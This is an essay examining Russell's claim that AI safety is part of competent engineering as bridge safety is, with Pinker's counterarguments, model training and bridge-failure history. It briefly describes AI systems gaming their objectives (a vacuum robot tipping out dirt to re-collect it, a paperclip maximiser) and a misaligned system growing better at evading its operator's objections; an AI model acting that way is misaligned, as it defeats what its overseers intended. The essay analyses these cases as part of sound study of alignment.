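# AI safety as part of engineering competence: the comparison with bridge building

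## What does the comparison with bridges claim?

In the bridge comparison, safety is part of building artificial intelligence (AI) competently. Engineers consider it part of their job to make a bridge stay up, and a bridge that collapses has failed as a bridge. By the same reasoning, people who build AI systems should count harmlessness as part of their job, and an AI system that harms people is badly engineered. Researchers and commentators have drawn opposite conclusions from this, some saying that AI developers must change how they work and others that there is no need to worry, because AI developers will manage as other engineers have. Critics of both views reply that bridges are a poor guide to machines that pursue goals, since a bridge has no goals.

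The version that people quote comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. He made the remark to John Bohannon of the journal *Science* in the interview *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015). The psychologist Steven Pinker repeated it in this form during a debate with Russell, recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020): "No one talks about building bridges that don't fall down ..."

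Russell did not make the comparison to reassure anybody. The year before the interview, he had joined the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a Cambridge research centre, to advise on AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In April 2015 he had told a United Nations meeting in Geneva about the danger of giving AI systems full control of military weapons.

### A remark about what the field should become

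The idea predates the remark. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment for the website Edge, Russell (2014) proposed that AI researchers change their field's goal from "pure intelligence" to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, reproduced the passage on its own site. Russell called this alignment an intrinsic part of AI and compared it with containment in nuclear fusion research. Fusion is in one respect a more revealing comparison than bridges, because it shows that a problem can be central to a field and still be unsolved. Physicists have worked for decades on keeping an extremely hot plasma away from the walls of its vessel, and nobody thinks of this work as easy or as separate from fusion research.

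In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter on the same theme and became its first signatory, as Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* reported that spring. The letter is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The signatories noted that AI research had so far focused on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose", and they asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Their stated aim was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

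*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge centre CSER, reported on 11 January that over 70 scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter. The total later passed 8,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the letter. So did Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who has since compared making AI safe with making turbojets reliable. By the end of March, about 300 research groups had applied for a share of the money Elon Musk gave for AI safety research.

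The wide range of signatories suggests that the letter committed them to rather little. They agreed that the research was worth doing, but did not have to agree on how hard it would be or whether AI developers would do it unprompted. Russell's view was stronger. *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI* (Krakovna, 2015), a notice of a lecture he gave in Cambridge, quotes his summary: "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". So when he spoke about bridges a few weeks later, he was describing a condition that civil engineers had reached and AI researchers had not.

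### The same remark as a reason not to worry

Pinker used the comparison for the opposite purpose. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his defence of progress, *Enlightenment Now* (2018), responds to several fears about AI. One is that an intelligent machine would seize power. Pinker argues that this confuses intelligence with motivation. Humans combine intelligence with a desire for dominance because natural selection produced both, but a designed system need not combine them. Another fear is that a machine would follow a careless instruction literally, so that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Pinker calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and a machine that can outwit humanity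 but can't work out what an instruction means.

Once readers drop these fantasies, Pinker says, AI is "like any other technology". Its makers develop it in increments, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He then cites Russell for the bridge remark and adds, paraphrasing Russell, that AI that is beneficial rather than dangerous is "simply AI".

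Pinker was blunter in a letter published on the blog Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He accused Russell of imagining an outlandish technology with no obvious safeguards and then announcing that we must have safeguards. "Well, yes; that's the point," Pinker wrote. He argued that nobody builds a complex product to do one thing regardless of all else, and gave his food processor as an example: "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard."

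Russell and Pinker can both use the sentence about bridges in good faith, because it describes how people talk in a mature profession. Whether AI developers belong to such a profession is a separate factual question. Russell thought they did not yet, while Pinker assumed they did, or nearly did. Pinker's argument depends on his list of what developers do (work in increments, satisfy several conditions, test and adjust), and the comparison with bridges only illustrates it.

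### Three claims and a food processor

Someone who makes the bridge comparison may be asserting any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The definitional claim is that a harmful AI system is by definition badly engineered. The predictive claim, which events can refute, is that competent engineers will make AI safe in the ordinary course of their work. The institutional claim is that AI safety does not need a separate field with its own researchers, training and organisations, because the work belongs to the field of AI.

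Pinker's food processor shows that these claims are independent. The blade can take off a fingertip, and a lock on the lid can stop the motor from running while the bowl is open. Suppose everybody, including the makers, agrees that a processor that cuts its owner is badly made. However, the makers test their machines on carrots, shoppers compare chopping speeds, and the hospitals that treat the injuries have no reason to report them to the makers, so years go by without a lock. Eventually, researchers who specialise in household injuries collect the cases and work out what kind of lock a curious child can't open. Here the definitional claim is true. The predictive claim is false because competent people doing ordinary work left the blade exposed, and the institutional claim is false because a separate field had to work out how to prevent the injuries.

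In another version of the case, people call a processor well engineered if it chops well and lasts, even if it injures someone, much as they would call a sharp knife good even if it had cut someone. The definitional claim is then false. Makers still fit locks because customers return machines that cut them, and each design office takes its lock from a published standard as routinely as it orders a motor, so the predictive claim is true. But injury specialists wrote the standard, and without them the design offices would have had nothing to copy, so the institutional claim is again false.

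The institutional claim alone would be true if people still used "well engineered" loosely but there were no angry customers. The makers would then leave out the lock because it costs money and they have no motive to add it. Any of their engineers could design one in an afternoon, so a one-line law would get it added without a new profession.

By itself, Russell's remark supports at most the definitional claim. Pinker reaches the predictive claim by adding his premise about how engineers behave, and anyone who doubts that premise can accept the comparison with bridges and still worry about AI. Russell plainly rejected the predictive claim as things stood in 2015, since he would otherwise have had no reason to ask for a reorientation. His position on the institutional claim is less clear. He wanted safety to be part of AI rather than a separate field, but he and the other signatories also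 wrote that the research had to draw on economics, law and philosophy.

### Objectives, capability and alignment

Unlike a bridge or a food processor, many AI systems select what to do. For example, Russell told Quanta Magazine that a chess program looks about a dozen moves ahead, estimates how useful each resulting position would be, and picks a move that should lead to a good one. This makes it a simple goal-directed system, meaning a system that selects actions by how well they are expected to bring about some outcome. In an interview with CNN (2023), Russell said that AI researchers have understood intelligence this way since the field began, in terms of how well a system's actions achieve its objectives.

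An objective is the measure of success that makers build or train a system to increase. For DQN, a program from the company DeepMind that learned to play Atari video games, the objective was the game score. The researchers gave it the screen image and that objective, with no information about aliens, bullets, or left and right. Within hours it played better than people.

Capability is what a system can accomplish when someone directs it at a task. Alignment is the degree to which it pursues what the people it should serve intend. Even a simple machine can be capable without being aligned. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the paper that accompanied the open letter, gives an example from Russell's textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner has the objective of cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and it can empty its own container.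 Its best strategy is to tip the dirt onto the floor, clean it up and repeat this forever. The robot is capable and does exactly what its objective rewards, but it is misaligned because its owner wanted a clean floor.

Russell and his co-authors use the case to separate two questions an engineer can ask: "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" The vacuum cleaner fails only on the second. This is awkward for the definitional claim, because the disciplines AI draws on have mostly trained people to answer the first. In the 2020 debate Russell pointed out that control theorists start from a cost function (a formula for how bad each result is) and design a controller to minimise the expected cost. Statisticians similarly start from a loss function. Neither group, he said, has much to say about where the right function comes from. By the standards these fields inherited,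 an engineer who optimises the wrong objective very well has done good work. Calling that bad engineering requires a wider notion of competence, which is roughly what Russell was asking for.

### How developers make a present-day model

A bridge designer chooses steel and concrete of known strength and calculates from these how much load the bridge can carry. Software engineers can sometimes work in a similar way. Russell and his co-authors describe AI systems made of modules, where engineers would prove properties of each module and then combine the proofs according to how the modules connect. The developers of today's leading AI models train them instead of working this way.

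Developers train a neural network, which is a vast number of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. In a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, the parameters start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. The developers feed in a passage from an enormous collection of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. They then compute a score called the loss, which is −log *p* if the network gave probability *p* to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a high loss.

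Next, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Each parameter θ becomes θ − η · ∂L/∂θ, where L is the average loss over a batch of text and η is a small step size. The developers repeat this over the whole collection. Afterwards they usually train the network further, on examples of good answers and with rewards for outputs that human raters prefer or that an automatic check accepts.

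Training makes millions of small corrections to a model to improve a score. The model's methods for adding two numbers or turning down a dangerous request are by-products of these corrections, not instructions that anyone wrote. The score measures success at prediction or approval from raters, which is related to what people want from the model but is not the same thing.

Specialists were surprised that training works at this scale. Russell said in 2020 that most people would not have expected it to succeed on a network with 20 million elements, a thousand layers deep and 20,000 units wide. Theorists can offer some guarantees for learned systems, usually that the error will not exceed ε with probability at least 1 − δ. But Russell, Dewey and Tegmark noted that these results mostly cover simple settings, such as examples drawn independently from one unchanging source, and even there need impractically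 large amounts of data to give a useful guarantee.

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to safety researchers, called the product of such training a "giant black box" and urged developers to build from "elements we understand" instead. A month later, Chambers (2024) relayed Russell's doubts in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a post to a system safety mailing list whose readers include people who work on railway and aircraft safety. Russell had asked in Paris how developers can prevent a particular behaviour if they lack "the faintest idea" of what produces it, and had admitted that he could not answer. Chambers himself complained that AI companies were ignoring fifty years of work on how to engineer safety-critical systems.

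Russell's phrase is a little too strong. Developers know the network's layout and training procedure exactly, can read every parameter, and can measure how the model behaves on any test case they write. But they cannot yet calculate from the parameters what it will do in an untested case, whereas a bridge designer calculates the effect of a load before construction begins.

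## Is a harmful system badly engineered by definition?

Developers cannot calculate what a trained model will do in untested cases, so some models will probably do harm that nobody planned. Someone who accepts the definitional claim would say that such a model was badly made, however well it did on its tests. The claim is only about what people should mean by "intelligent", "capable" and "well engineered", so developers cannot use it to predict what a model will do or to avoid the harm.

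### A car with brakes

In the 2020 debate recorded by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker's main example was a car. Its designers aim for more than getting from A to B as fast as possible, so they also fit brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter to reduce poisonous exhaust gases. Brakes are part of what makes a car good, and a car without them is badly engineered. Pinker takes the same view of an AI system that pursues one goal and ignores the damage it does.

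Pinker was answering thought experiments from the literature on AI risk. In the best known, someone tells a machine to make paper clips and it turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paper clips. In a passage that appears in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker called such a machine "artificially stupid". In his 2019 letter to Why Evolution Is True, he played on the initials of AI, writing that such a machine is artificial but "not in the least bit I".

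Pinker gives the fullest statement of this view in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that choosing the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals is "not an add-on to intelligence that engineers might forget to install". If he is right, a developer who leaves out concern for people has failed to build an intelligent machine, rather than built one that lacks safeguards.

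People who argue about AI safety online use a similar example, in which a self-driving car crosses town without a wrong turn but runs the stop signs and scatters pedestrians. They say this car is less capable than one that stops. The passenger may have entered only an address, but she also wanted a trip on which nobody died, which the car failed to provide.

The example is persuasive, but the verdict on the car depends on how we describe its task, because capability is always capability at some task. The car is good at reaching the address but bad at crossing town safely. When safety researchers say that safety is independent of capability, they usually mean that developers can increase one without increasing the other. Even if everyone agrees that stopping is part of driving well, an engineer could still teach this car to find quicker routes and take corners better without making it run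 fewer stop signs.

### Russell's reply

Russell answered Pinker by proposing that they stop using the word "intelligent", which he thought Pinker was using to mean that a machine always behaves as we wish it would. "Of course, if you define intelligence that way, then there isn't an issue," he said. But the definition does not help with the remaining question of how to create such a machine. Russell said that developers' current methods are to build something very good at achieving an objective and then give it one. He did not think giving it several objectives would solve the problem.

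Pinker does not always use "intelligence" as most people do, which weakens one reply he could make, that he is only following ordinary usage. In *Tech Prophecy* he defines intelligence as "the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal" and adds that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". In the debate he said that he and Russell probably agreed that intelligence does not imply any particular goals, "at least not by definition". A machine that found ingenious ways of turning a planet into paper clips would be intelligent by this definition, but not by the one in his argument about the car. Pinker needs the narrow definition to show that a clever machine would not automatically want power and the wide one to show that it would automatically have good sense, but he can't use both in the same argument.

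Russell avoids the difficulty by distinguishing intelligent machines from beneficial ones. Machines have no objectives of their own, Russell (2019) wrote in the New York Times, so people give them objectives, and the more intelligent a machine is, the more likely it is to complete the one it has. Machines are beneficial "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve our ...". The robot vacuum cleaner that tips out its dirt to collect it again meets the definition of intelligence very well but the definition of benefit badly. Better planning would make it more intelligent in Russell's sense without making its owner's floor any cleaner.

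Pinker does not have to adopt these meanings, but the factual question is the same whichever meanings we choose. In Russell's terms, it is whether developers know how to make intelligent machines beneficial, which in Pinker's terms becomes whether the machines they know how to make are intelligent. Switching to Pinker's terms gives someone who worried about the answer no reason to worry less.

### Torres on Pinker's quotations

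Pinker told Russell during the debate that he had quoted him on bridges because Russell "made the point well". Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies threats to human survival, had already accused Pinker of using people's words against their meaning. The accusation appears in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (Torres, 2019), a Salon article about the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*.

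Torres had written to some of the people Pinker quoted, including Eric Zencey, a political economist who once wrote that there is "seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey replied that the quotation was "accurate but taken completely out of context", and that he did not want readers to think he doubted the danger of ecological catastrophe. Torres's longer critique, *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, traces the line to a 1988 essay. Pinker had quoted it second-hand from a magazine article that gave no source.

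The more serious complaint was that Pinker had listed Russell among the AI experts who are publicly sceptical that advanced AI threatens an existential catastrophe. Russell told Torres by email that this was "an incorrect characterization".

In the letter to Why Evolution Is True, Pinker answered that the disputed quotations were "apt sayings, not empirical summaries or even attributions of positions". This is a fair defence of the line from Zencey, since a writer may borrow a good phrase from someone who disagrees with him. It doesn't justify including Russell, because putting someone on a list of sceptics does attribute a position to him. Pinker defended that choice separately, on the grounds that Russell had written in the article Pinker relied on that "there are reasons for optimism", and had listed five ways in which people would manage the risks.

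Russell later gave this second defence some support when he said in the debate that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He thought people would probably get early warnings and either solve the problem or restrict the technology. But this forecast assumes that people will heed the warnings, so it is not a reason to dismiss them. Russell also said that people cannot deal with ways of failing that they refuse to discuss.

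Torres does not discuss the bridge remark in the Salon article or in the part of the longer critique that deals with Zencey. Pinker quotes Russell accurately, but the "apt sayings" defence would not fit this case very well. Pinker credits Russell with the point as well as the phrasing, and Russell had been describing what AI research ought to become. Russell did not object to the quotation in the debate.

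### Users, bystanders and clients

So far the argument has been about the word "intelligent". "Well engineered" is a better test of the definitional claim, because people have long applied it to machines, and whether they apply it to a harmful machine depends on who gets hurt.

Of the car parts Pinker lists, the brakes and steering wheel protect the buyer along with everyone else on the road. The muffler and catalytic converter mostly benefit other people, and the buyer would barely notice if the converter were missing. American carmakers began fitting converters to most of their cars only in the 1975 model year, after Congress ordered large cuts in exhaust pollution in 1970. Plenty of engineers and drivers in the 1960s thought the best cars of the day were very well engineered. Anyone who applies the definition strictly must say they were all wrong. That is a possible view, but it gives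 "well engineered" a new meaning instead of its usual one.

The same difficulty came up in the debate over a much larger harm, the damage done by fossil fuels. Russell borrowed a comparison from Danny Hillis, an American computer scientist, who suggests viewing the fossil fuel industry as an AI system. In this comparison, the industry pursues something like profit with little regard for much else that people care about, and so far it has outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker offered a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source of it, and nobody has had to pay for the damage to outsiders, which economists call an externality.

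Pinker's explanation may well be the better one, but it does not support the claim that a harmful system is badly engineered by definition. It describes products that work, satisfy their buyers, and do enormous harm to people who never bought them. For example, the turbine in a gas-fired power station can be superbly engineered even though the station warms the climate.

Harm to users seems an easier case for the claim that a harmful system is badly engineered by definition, because users can complain or buy something else, though the user is not always the client. Russell described an exchange on Facebook with LeCun, who worked for the company. LeCun had argued that there was no real risk, because only very stupid people would release a powerful system worldwide with the wrong objective. Russell asked whether he meant an objective like maximising click-through, the rate at which people click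 on what the site shows them. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped using click-through years before. When Russell asked why, LeCun said it had been the incorrect objective.

Russell's story shows that capable engineers at a rich company deployed an objective that one of the company's leading researchers later called incorrect. It does not show that they dropped the objective because it harmed users, since click-through can also be a poor guide to what makes money. We also have only Russell's account of the conversation. Either way, the researcher made this judgment after the system had been running for years. A definition that identifies bad engineering only in retrospect would not have helped the people deciding whether to switch the system on very much.

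The claim that a harmful system is badly engineered by definition can't be literally true, because a missile that hits its target harms people as a result of good engineering. Limiting the claim to unintended harm would require deciding whose intentions count, since the missile's owner intends the harm and the people it hits do not. That decision depends on whom engineers should answer to, which the definition of engineering does not specify.

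### A delivery contract

Suppose a courier company buys a routing system under a contract with four measures: the share of parcels that arrive within the promised hour, fuel per parcel, drivers' overtime, and complaints from recipients. The system does well on all four. At twenty to nine each morning, it routes thirty vans down a street beside a primary school because that is four minutes faster than the main road. Its journey times come from records of earlier trips, some by drivers who mounted the pavement to get round parked cars, so a driver who slows to walking pace falls behind schedule. Over one winter, vans hit two children. The police blame the drivers. Injuries to pedestrians don't affect any of the four measures, and the company renews the contract.

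The manager who signed the contract and the children's parents could agree on every fact about the vans and still disagree about whether the system is well engineered. The manager says it is, judging by what the company asked for, while the parents say it isn't, judging by what it did to the street. If a harmful system is badly engineered by definition, the parents are right. I think most people would agree with them, and a profession could reasonably decide to adopt their standard.

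What to do next, though, depends on how the system came to use the street. A specification states in advance what a system must and must not do, and under which conditions. If this system's specification required it to avoid school streets at opening time, and a programmer forgot that the clocks had changed, then even the manager will call it bad engineering, and correcting the clock will keep the vans away.

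Or perhaps nobody thought about pedestrians at all. The supplier's engineers had come from web advertising, where a bad recommendation doesn't physically injure anyone, and it was nobody's job to ask who else would be on the road. In that case, it would help to train the engineers to look for hazards, or to have someone from outside review the system before it goes into use.

In another version, an engineer noticed the school and worked out that avoiding it would add eleven pence to the cost of each parcel. The courier company refused because its competitors would not pay that either. This engineer did her job, and a more skilful one would have got the same answer. If the council closed the street to vans for an hour each morning, it would protect the children better than any improvement in her training, and every courier would bear the same cost.

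By the definition, the system is badly engineered in every version, but the parents still need to know whether to ask for a software update, better-trained engineers or a new traffic rule.

### An assistant who buys apples

The phrase "badly engineered" also fails to distinguish an AI with the wrong aim from one that makes mistakes while pursuing the right aim. Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, drew this distinction in his 2018 essay *Clarifying "AI alignment"*. He calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano counts this assistant as aligned because it was trying to get her what she wanted. An AI that is not trying to do what she wants is misaligned, even if it brings home oranges every week because doing so suits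 some other aim.

"Trying" is a loose word for software, and Christiano did not claim to have made it precise. For a system that selects actions by their expected results, it means roughly that the system selects for the results its operator wants. The difference between the two faults matters in practice because improvement affects them differently. If the assistant learns more about its operator, it will stop buying apples. If an AI is aiming at something else, the same knowledge may make it better at achieving that aim and at avoiding its operator's objections.

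Pinker's argument works best against mistakes like the apples, or the machine that floods a town by misreading an instruction, since working out what people mean is part of what we expect from a clever machine. But understanding what people want is different from acting on it. A confidence trickster gets his victim's money by understanding her wishes extremely well, and nobody would call him stupid. A machine that understood people equally well but did not try to do what they want would not be making the mistake Pinker describes, and calling it unintelligent would not protect its operator.

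Christiano's distinction also has a limit, as the delivery contract shows. The courier company is the operator, and it wants parcels delivered quickly and cheaply. A routing system that tries to give the company what it wants, and succeeds, is aligned with its operator in Christiano's sense even while the vans are hitting children. So a developer could solve the problem he describes and still produce systems that would be unacceptable under a definition centred on harm. To avoid this, someone has to decide whose wishes, besides the operator's, the system should serve.

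### What a profession could do with the definition

Even so, there are good reasons to adopt the definition. If AI developers agreed that a harmful system is unfinished, the routing supplier could not call its product complete unless someone was counting injuries to pedestrians. A maker of self-driving cars could not publish a score for driving ability that left out the stop signs. An engineer who objected to the route past the school would be reporting a fault in the product, which is easier to raise at work than a moral objection. These effects are close to what Russell wanted when he asked researchers to make alignment an intrinsic part of their field.

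Developers would still have to work out how to meet the standard, pay for it and decide whose injuries count. The definition also becomes misleading when someone uses it to protect a prediction. In his 2019 letter, Pinker wrote that no one would ever implement a machine with the single goal of making paper clips. As a forecast of what developers will do, this could turn out to be false. If a company did build such a machine, a defender of the forecast might reply that real engineers would never have done it. The defender would then be counting as real engineers only those whose machines had caused no harm, so no event could prove the forecast wrong.

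His forecast would be useful only if he could identify the competent developers before their systems hurt anyone, using some test other than the absence of harm. A town that wants a bridge can assess civil engineers before anyone drives across it by checking their licences, having other engineers review their calculations, and comparing the design with a published code.

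## How did bridges become safe?

In the 1880s, the United States had no engineering licences and no national code for bridge design. In *Bridge Disasters in America* (1887), the engineer George Vose complained that anyone could open a workshop and sell bridges without knowing how to build them. He said that at least forty American bridges fell every year. He described how county commissioners in New England asked a well-known bridge engineer to supervise the building of an iron road bridge. The engineer looked at the plans, told them the design was unsafe and refused to take part unless they changed it. They built it as planned because it was cheap. The bridge was still standing when Vose wrote, and the commissioners cited it as proof that they had been right.

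People who compare AI with bridges usually have today's bridges in mind, but the comparison depends on how bridges became safe. If competent engineers made them safe in the ordinary course of their work, that is some evidence that AI developers will do the same.

### Bridge failures in the nineteenth century

The best figures on bridge failures are for railway bridges. In *Engineering Success and Disaster* (1999), the economic historian Mark Aldrich used counts that two engineers made at the time to estimate failure rates for American railway bridges more than 20 feet long. In 1888 and 1889, about one iron bridge in 4,445 failed each year, and one wooden bridge in 726. At that rate, an iron bridge would have had about a 1 in 60 chance of failing within 75 years. The true rates were probably higher, because the counts left out bridges destroyed by flood or fire when no train was on them. When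 Theodore Cooper, one of the two engineers, asked the Board of Trade in London for British figures, officials told him there were none, although most people believed that British bridges were much safer.

Comparatively few of these bridges broke under the weight of a train. Some fell because a train struck them, and Cooper and many of his colleagues did not count these as engineering failures. Charles Stowell, New York State's bridge engineer, disagreed. In 1889 he predicted that people would one day consider the collapse of an iron bridge in an ordinary train accident "discreditable to its builder." Stowell wanted bridge builders to take a wider view of their job, as Russell would later want AI researchers to do.

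Many engineers who built weak bridges did so knowingly. Trains kept getting heavier, so a railway could either build a strong bridge at the start or build a light one and reinforce it later. Albert Robinson, an engineer on the Rock Island railway, calculated that for spans of up to 100 feet the strong bridge would have been cheaper at an interest rate of 5 per cent. But Aldrich points out that at 8 per cent most of the strong bridges would not have paid for themselves, and concludes that overloaded bridges were probably the result of rational choices. Better training would not have changed those choices much.

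In other cases, the designer lacked knowledge that his profession already had. In December 1876, a bridge at Ashtabula, Ohio, collapsed under an express train, killing 89 people. Amasa Stone, the railway's president, had designed it himself. Its upper beams were only 1.6 times as strong as their load required, while good practice called for at least five times. Cooper wrote that "its failure has taught us nothing that we did not know before."

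### The Tay, Quebec, Tacoma Narrows and Silver bridges

On the night of 28 December 1879, a storm blew down the highest girders of the Tay Bridge in Scotland while a train was crossing, killing everyone on board, perhaps as many as 75 people. A court of inquiry found that the cross bracing and its fastenings were too weak for the gale. Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, wrote in American Scientist (2004) that the designer, Thomas Bouch, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that the bridge may have met that night. More recent investigators examined enlarged photographs of the wreckage and found many broken lugs, the fittings that held the bracing bars. They argued that shaking from passing trains had fatigued the metal. After the disaster, engineers kept building truss bridges but designed them for much stronger winds and took more care over details.

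Bouch also lost the commission for a bridge over the Firth of Forth. His successors designed a massive cantilever bridge, in which arms reach out from the piers to support the span. It succeeded, and engineers elsewhere copied it. In 1907, builders were putting up an even longer one over the St Lawrence near Quebec when steel members buckled and the structure fell. Eleven of the 86 workers on it survived. A royal commission criticised the disorganised way the engineers had designed and built it. The chief consulting engineer was Theodore Cooper, who had thought there was nothing to learn from Ashtabula. He had never visited the site. The principal design engineer had gone there but had no field experience, so he could not interpret the warning signs. The builders eventually completed a cantilever at Quebec, but designers of the longest spans turned to suspension bridges.

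In the early nineteenth century, several suspension bridges collapsed in the wind or under marching soldiers. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those collapses before he built his own bridges, and he used stiffening trusses and diagonal cables to keep the decks steady. This worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the danger and gradually left the stiffening out.

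The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 without stiffening trusses. *The 30 year failure cycle*, by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, reports that its span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio for the George Washington Bridge in New York, and that its deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot. In November a wind of 42 miles an hour set the deck moving until it tore apart, though nobody died. The investigators concluded that the designer, Leon Moisseiff, had followed the accepted practice of his day. Engineers then began serious research on how wind acts on long, slender structures, and the replacement bridge had stiffening trusses.

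The Silver Bridge, between Ohio and West Virginia, had stood for 39 years when it fell in the evening rush hour of 15 December 1967, killing 46 people. It hung from chains of steel bars joined by pins at their ends. A crack about a tenth of an inch deep had formed in one bar, and when that bar broke, the chain separated and the whole bridge collapsed. Congress responded in 1968 by ordering national standards for bridge inspection. Inspectors now give special attention to bridges in which the failure of one member could bring down a span.

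### How success misled designers

In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. They focused on the Tay, Quebec and Tacoma Narrows bridges, the Dee Bridge, an iron railway bridge that fell in England in 1847, and two steel box-girder bridges that collapsed during construction in 1970. They argued that the designers had provided the strength that accepted methods called for, and that the bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Something that hardly mattered in the early bridges of a type, such as the effect of wind on a heavy deck, became decisive as engineers made later ones longer and lighter. By then people had forgotten the method's limits, and somebody "simply extended the design method once too often".

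Each bridge that stayed up made the next one look safer than it was. The government inspector disliked the Dee Bridge's design, but he more or less admitted that he passed it in 1846 because so many similar bridges seemed to be standing without trouble. There were usually warnings before a collapse. Before the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell, engineers had seen the Golden Gate Bridge undulate slightly in the wind and the Thousand Islands Bridge oscillate dangerously.

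Sibly and Walker also noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart, and wondered whether that was how long it took one generation of engineers to lose touch with the last. They offered this only as "a point for discussion". Petroski went further, speculating that a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from its towers by straight cables, would fail around 2000. None did, but he then counted two new footbridges, in Paris and London, which had swayed so much that officials closed them. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, Petroski told the magazine Discover that the date "might still be in the range", but he later excluded it because the cause was undersized steel plates rather than any new behaviour. The cycle is weak evidence of anything, because it rests on a handful of dates picked from 143 accidents, with so much freedom about what to count. Sibly and Walker's explanation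 of the collapses does not depend on it.

Petroski (1995) observes in *Case Histories and the Study of Structural Failures* that engineers seem to have paid least attention to the lessons of past failures when their technology was changing fastest. Between the 1840s and the 1930s, bridge builders steadily improved their methods of analysis but also had some of their worst collapses. Anyone who uses bridges to predict the future of AI should consider those ninety years as well as the quieter period since.

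### Designing for a probability of failure

Vose thought that the safety of a bridge was usually a matter "of fact and of arithmetic". If we know the load and how much a square inch of iron will hold, we can divide the first by the second to find how much iron the bridge needs. Since neither number is exact, engineers made each part several times stronger than the calculation required, and chose the multiple, called the factor of safety, by judgement. In the late 1970s, specialists in structural reliability began to turn their methods into design codes that used probability instead.

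Let *R* be the strength of one part of a bridge, such as a girder, and *Q* the load on it in the same units. The part holds as long as *R* is greater than *Q*. Both are uncertain, because two girders of the same design differ a little in strength and nobody knows exactly what the heaviest traffic of the next 75 years will be. Write μ for the mean of each quantity and σ for its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread around the mean. The margin *R* − *Q* then has a mean of μR − μQ. If strength and load vary independently, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(σR² + σQ²). The reliability index, β, is the number of these standard deviations between the mean margin and zero:

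β = (μR − μQ) / √(σR² + σQ²)

If *R* and *Q* are also normally distributed, meaning that their values follow a bell curve, then so is the margin. The probability that the load exceeds the strength is Φ(−β), where Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of *x*. In more complicated cases the probability is hard to calculate directly, so engineers work with β (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017, *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*).

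Suppose a girder has a mean strength of 200 and a mean load of 100, each with a standard deviation of 20. The mean margin is 100, and its standard deviation is √(400 + 400), or about 28.3. So β is 100 / 28.3, about 3.5, and the failure probability is about 2 in 10,000.

On average, this girder is twice as strong as it needs to be. The same is true of a second girder with the same means but standard deviations of 40, yet its β is only about 1.8 and its failure probability is nearly 4 in 100, roughly 190 times that of the first. An engineer therefore cannot judge a girder's risk from the ratio of mean strength to mean load alone.

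The American code for road bridges has almost the same target as the first girder. AISC's *Limit States* (2022), a chapter of a design handbook for steel bridges, gives the code's general target for β as 3.5. AASHTO (2010), the association of state highway officials that publishes the code, put the corresponding probability at 2 in 10,000 over a bridge's 75-year design life, or about 2.7 in a million per year.

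The annual figure is about 80 times lower than the rate at which iron railway bridges failed in 1888 and 1889, but the two are not directly comparable. Aldrich's rate covers whole bridges that failed, while the code's target is a calculated probability for a single member. A modern bridge usually survives when one girder loses strength because the deck passes the load to the neighbouring girders, so the whole bridge should be safer than the target suggests. But the calculation does not cover blunders such as the undersized plates in Minneapolis.

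ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008) explains that the code writers analysed a sample of bridges designed by an earlier method, found that the average failure probability of a member was about 2 in 10,000, and made that the target. They did not derive it from a decision about how much risk the public should accept. Some short bridges had probabilities as high as 6 in 100, and engineers did not consider those unsafe either. The code writers could reasonably aim to match the sample because its bridges belonged to a tradition that had worked for decades, a record that people writing a code for a new kind of machine would not have.

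### When the calculation goes wrong

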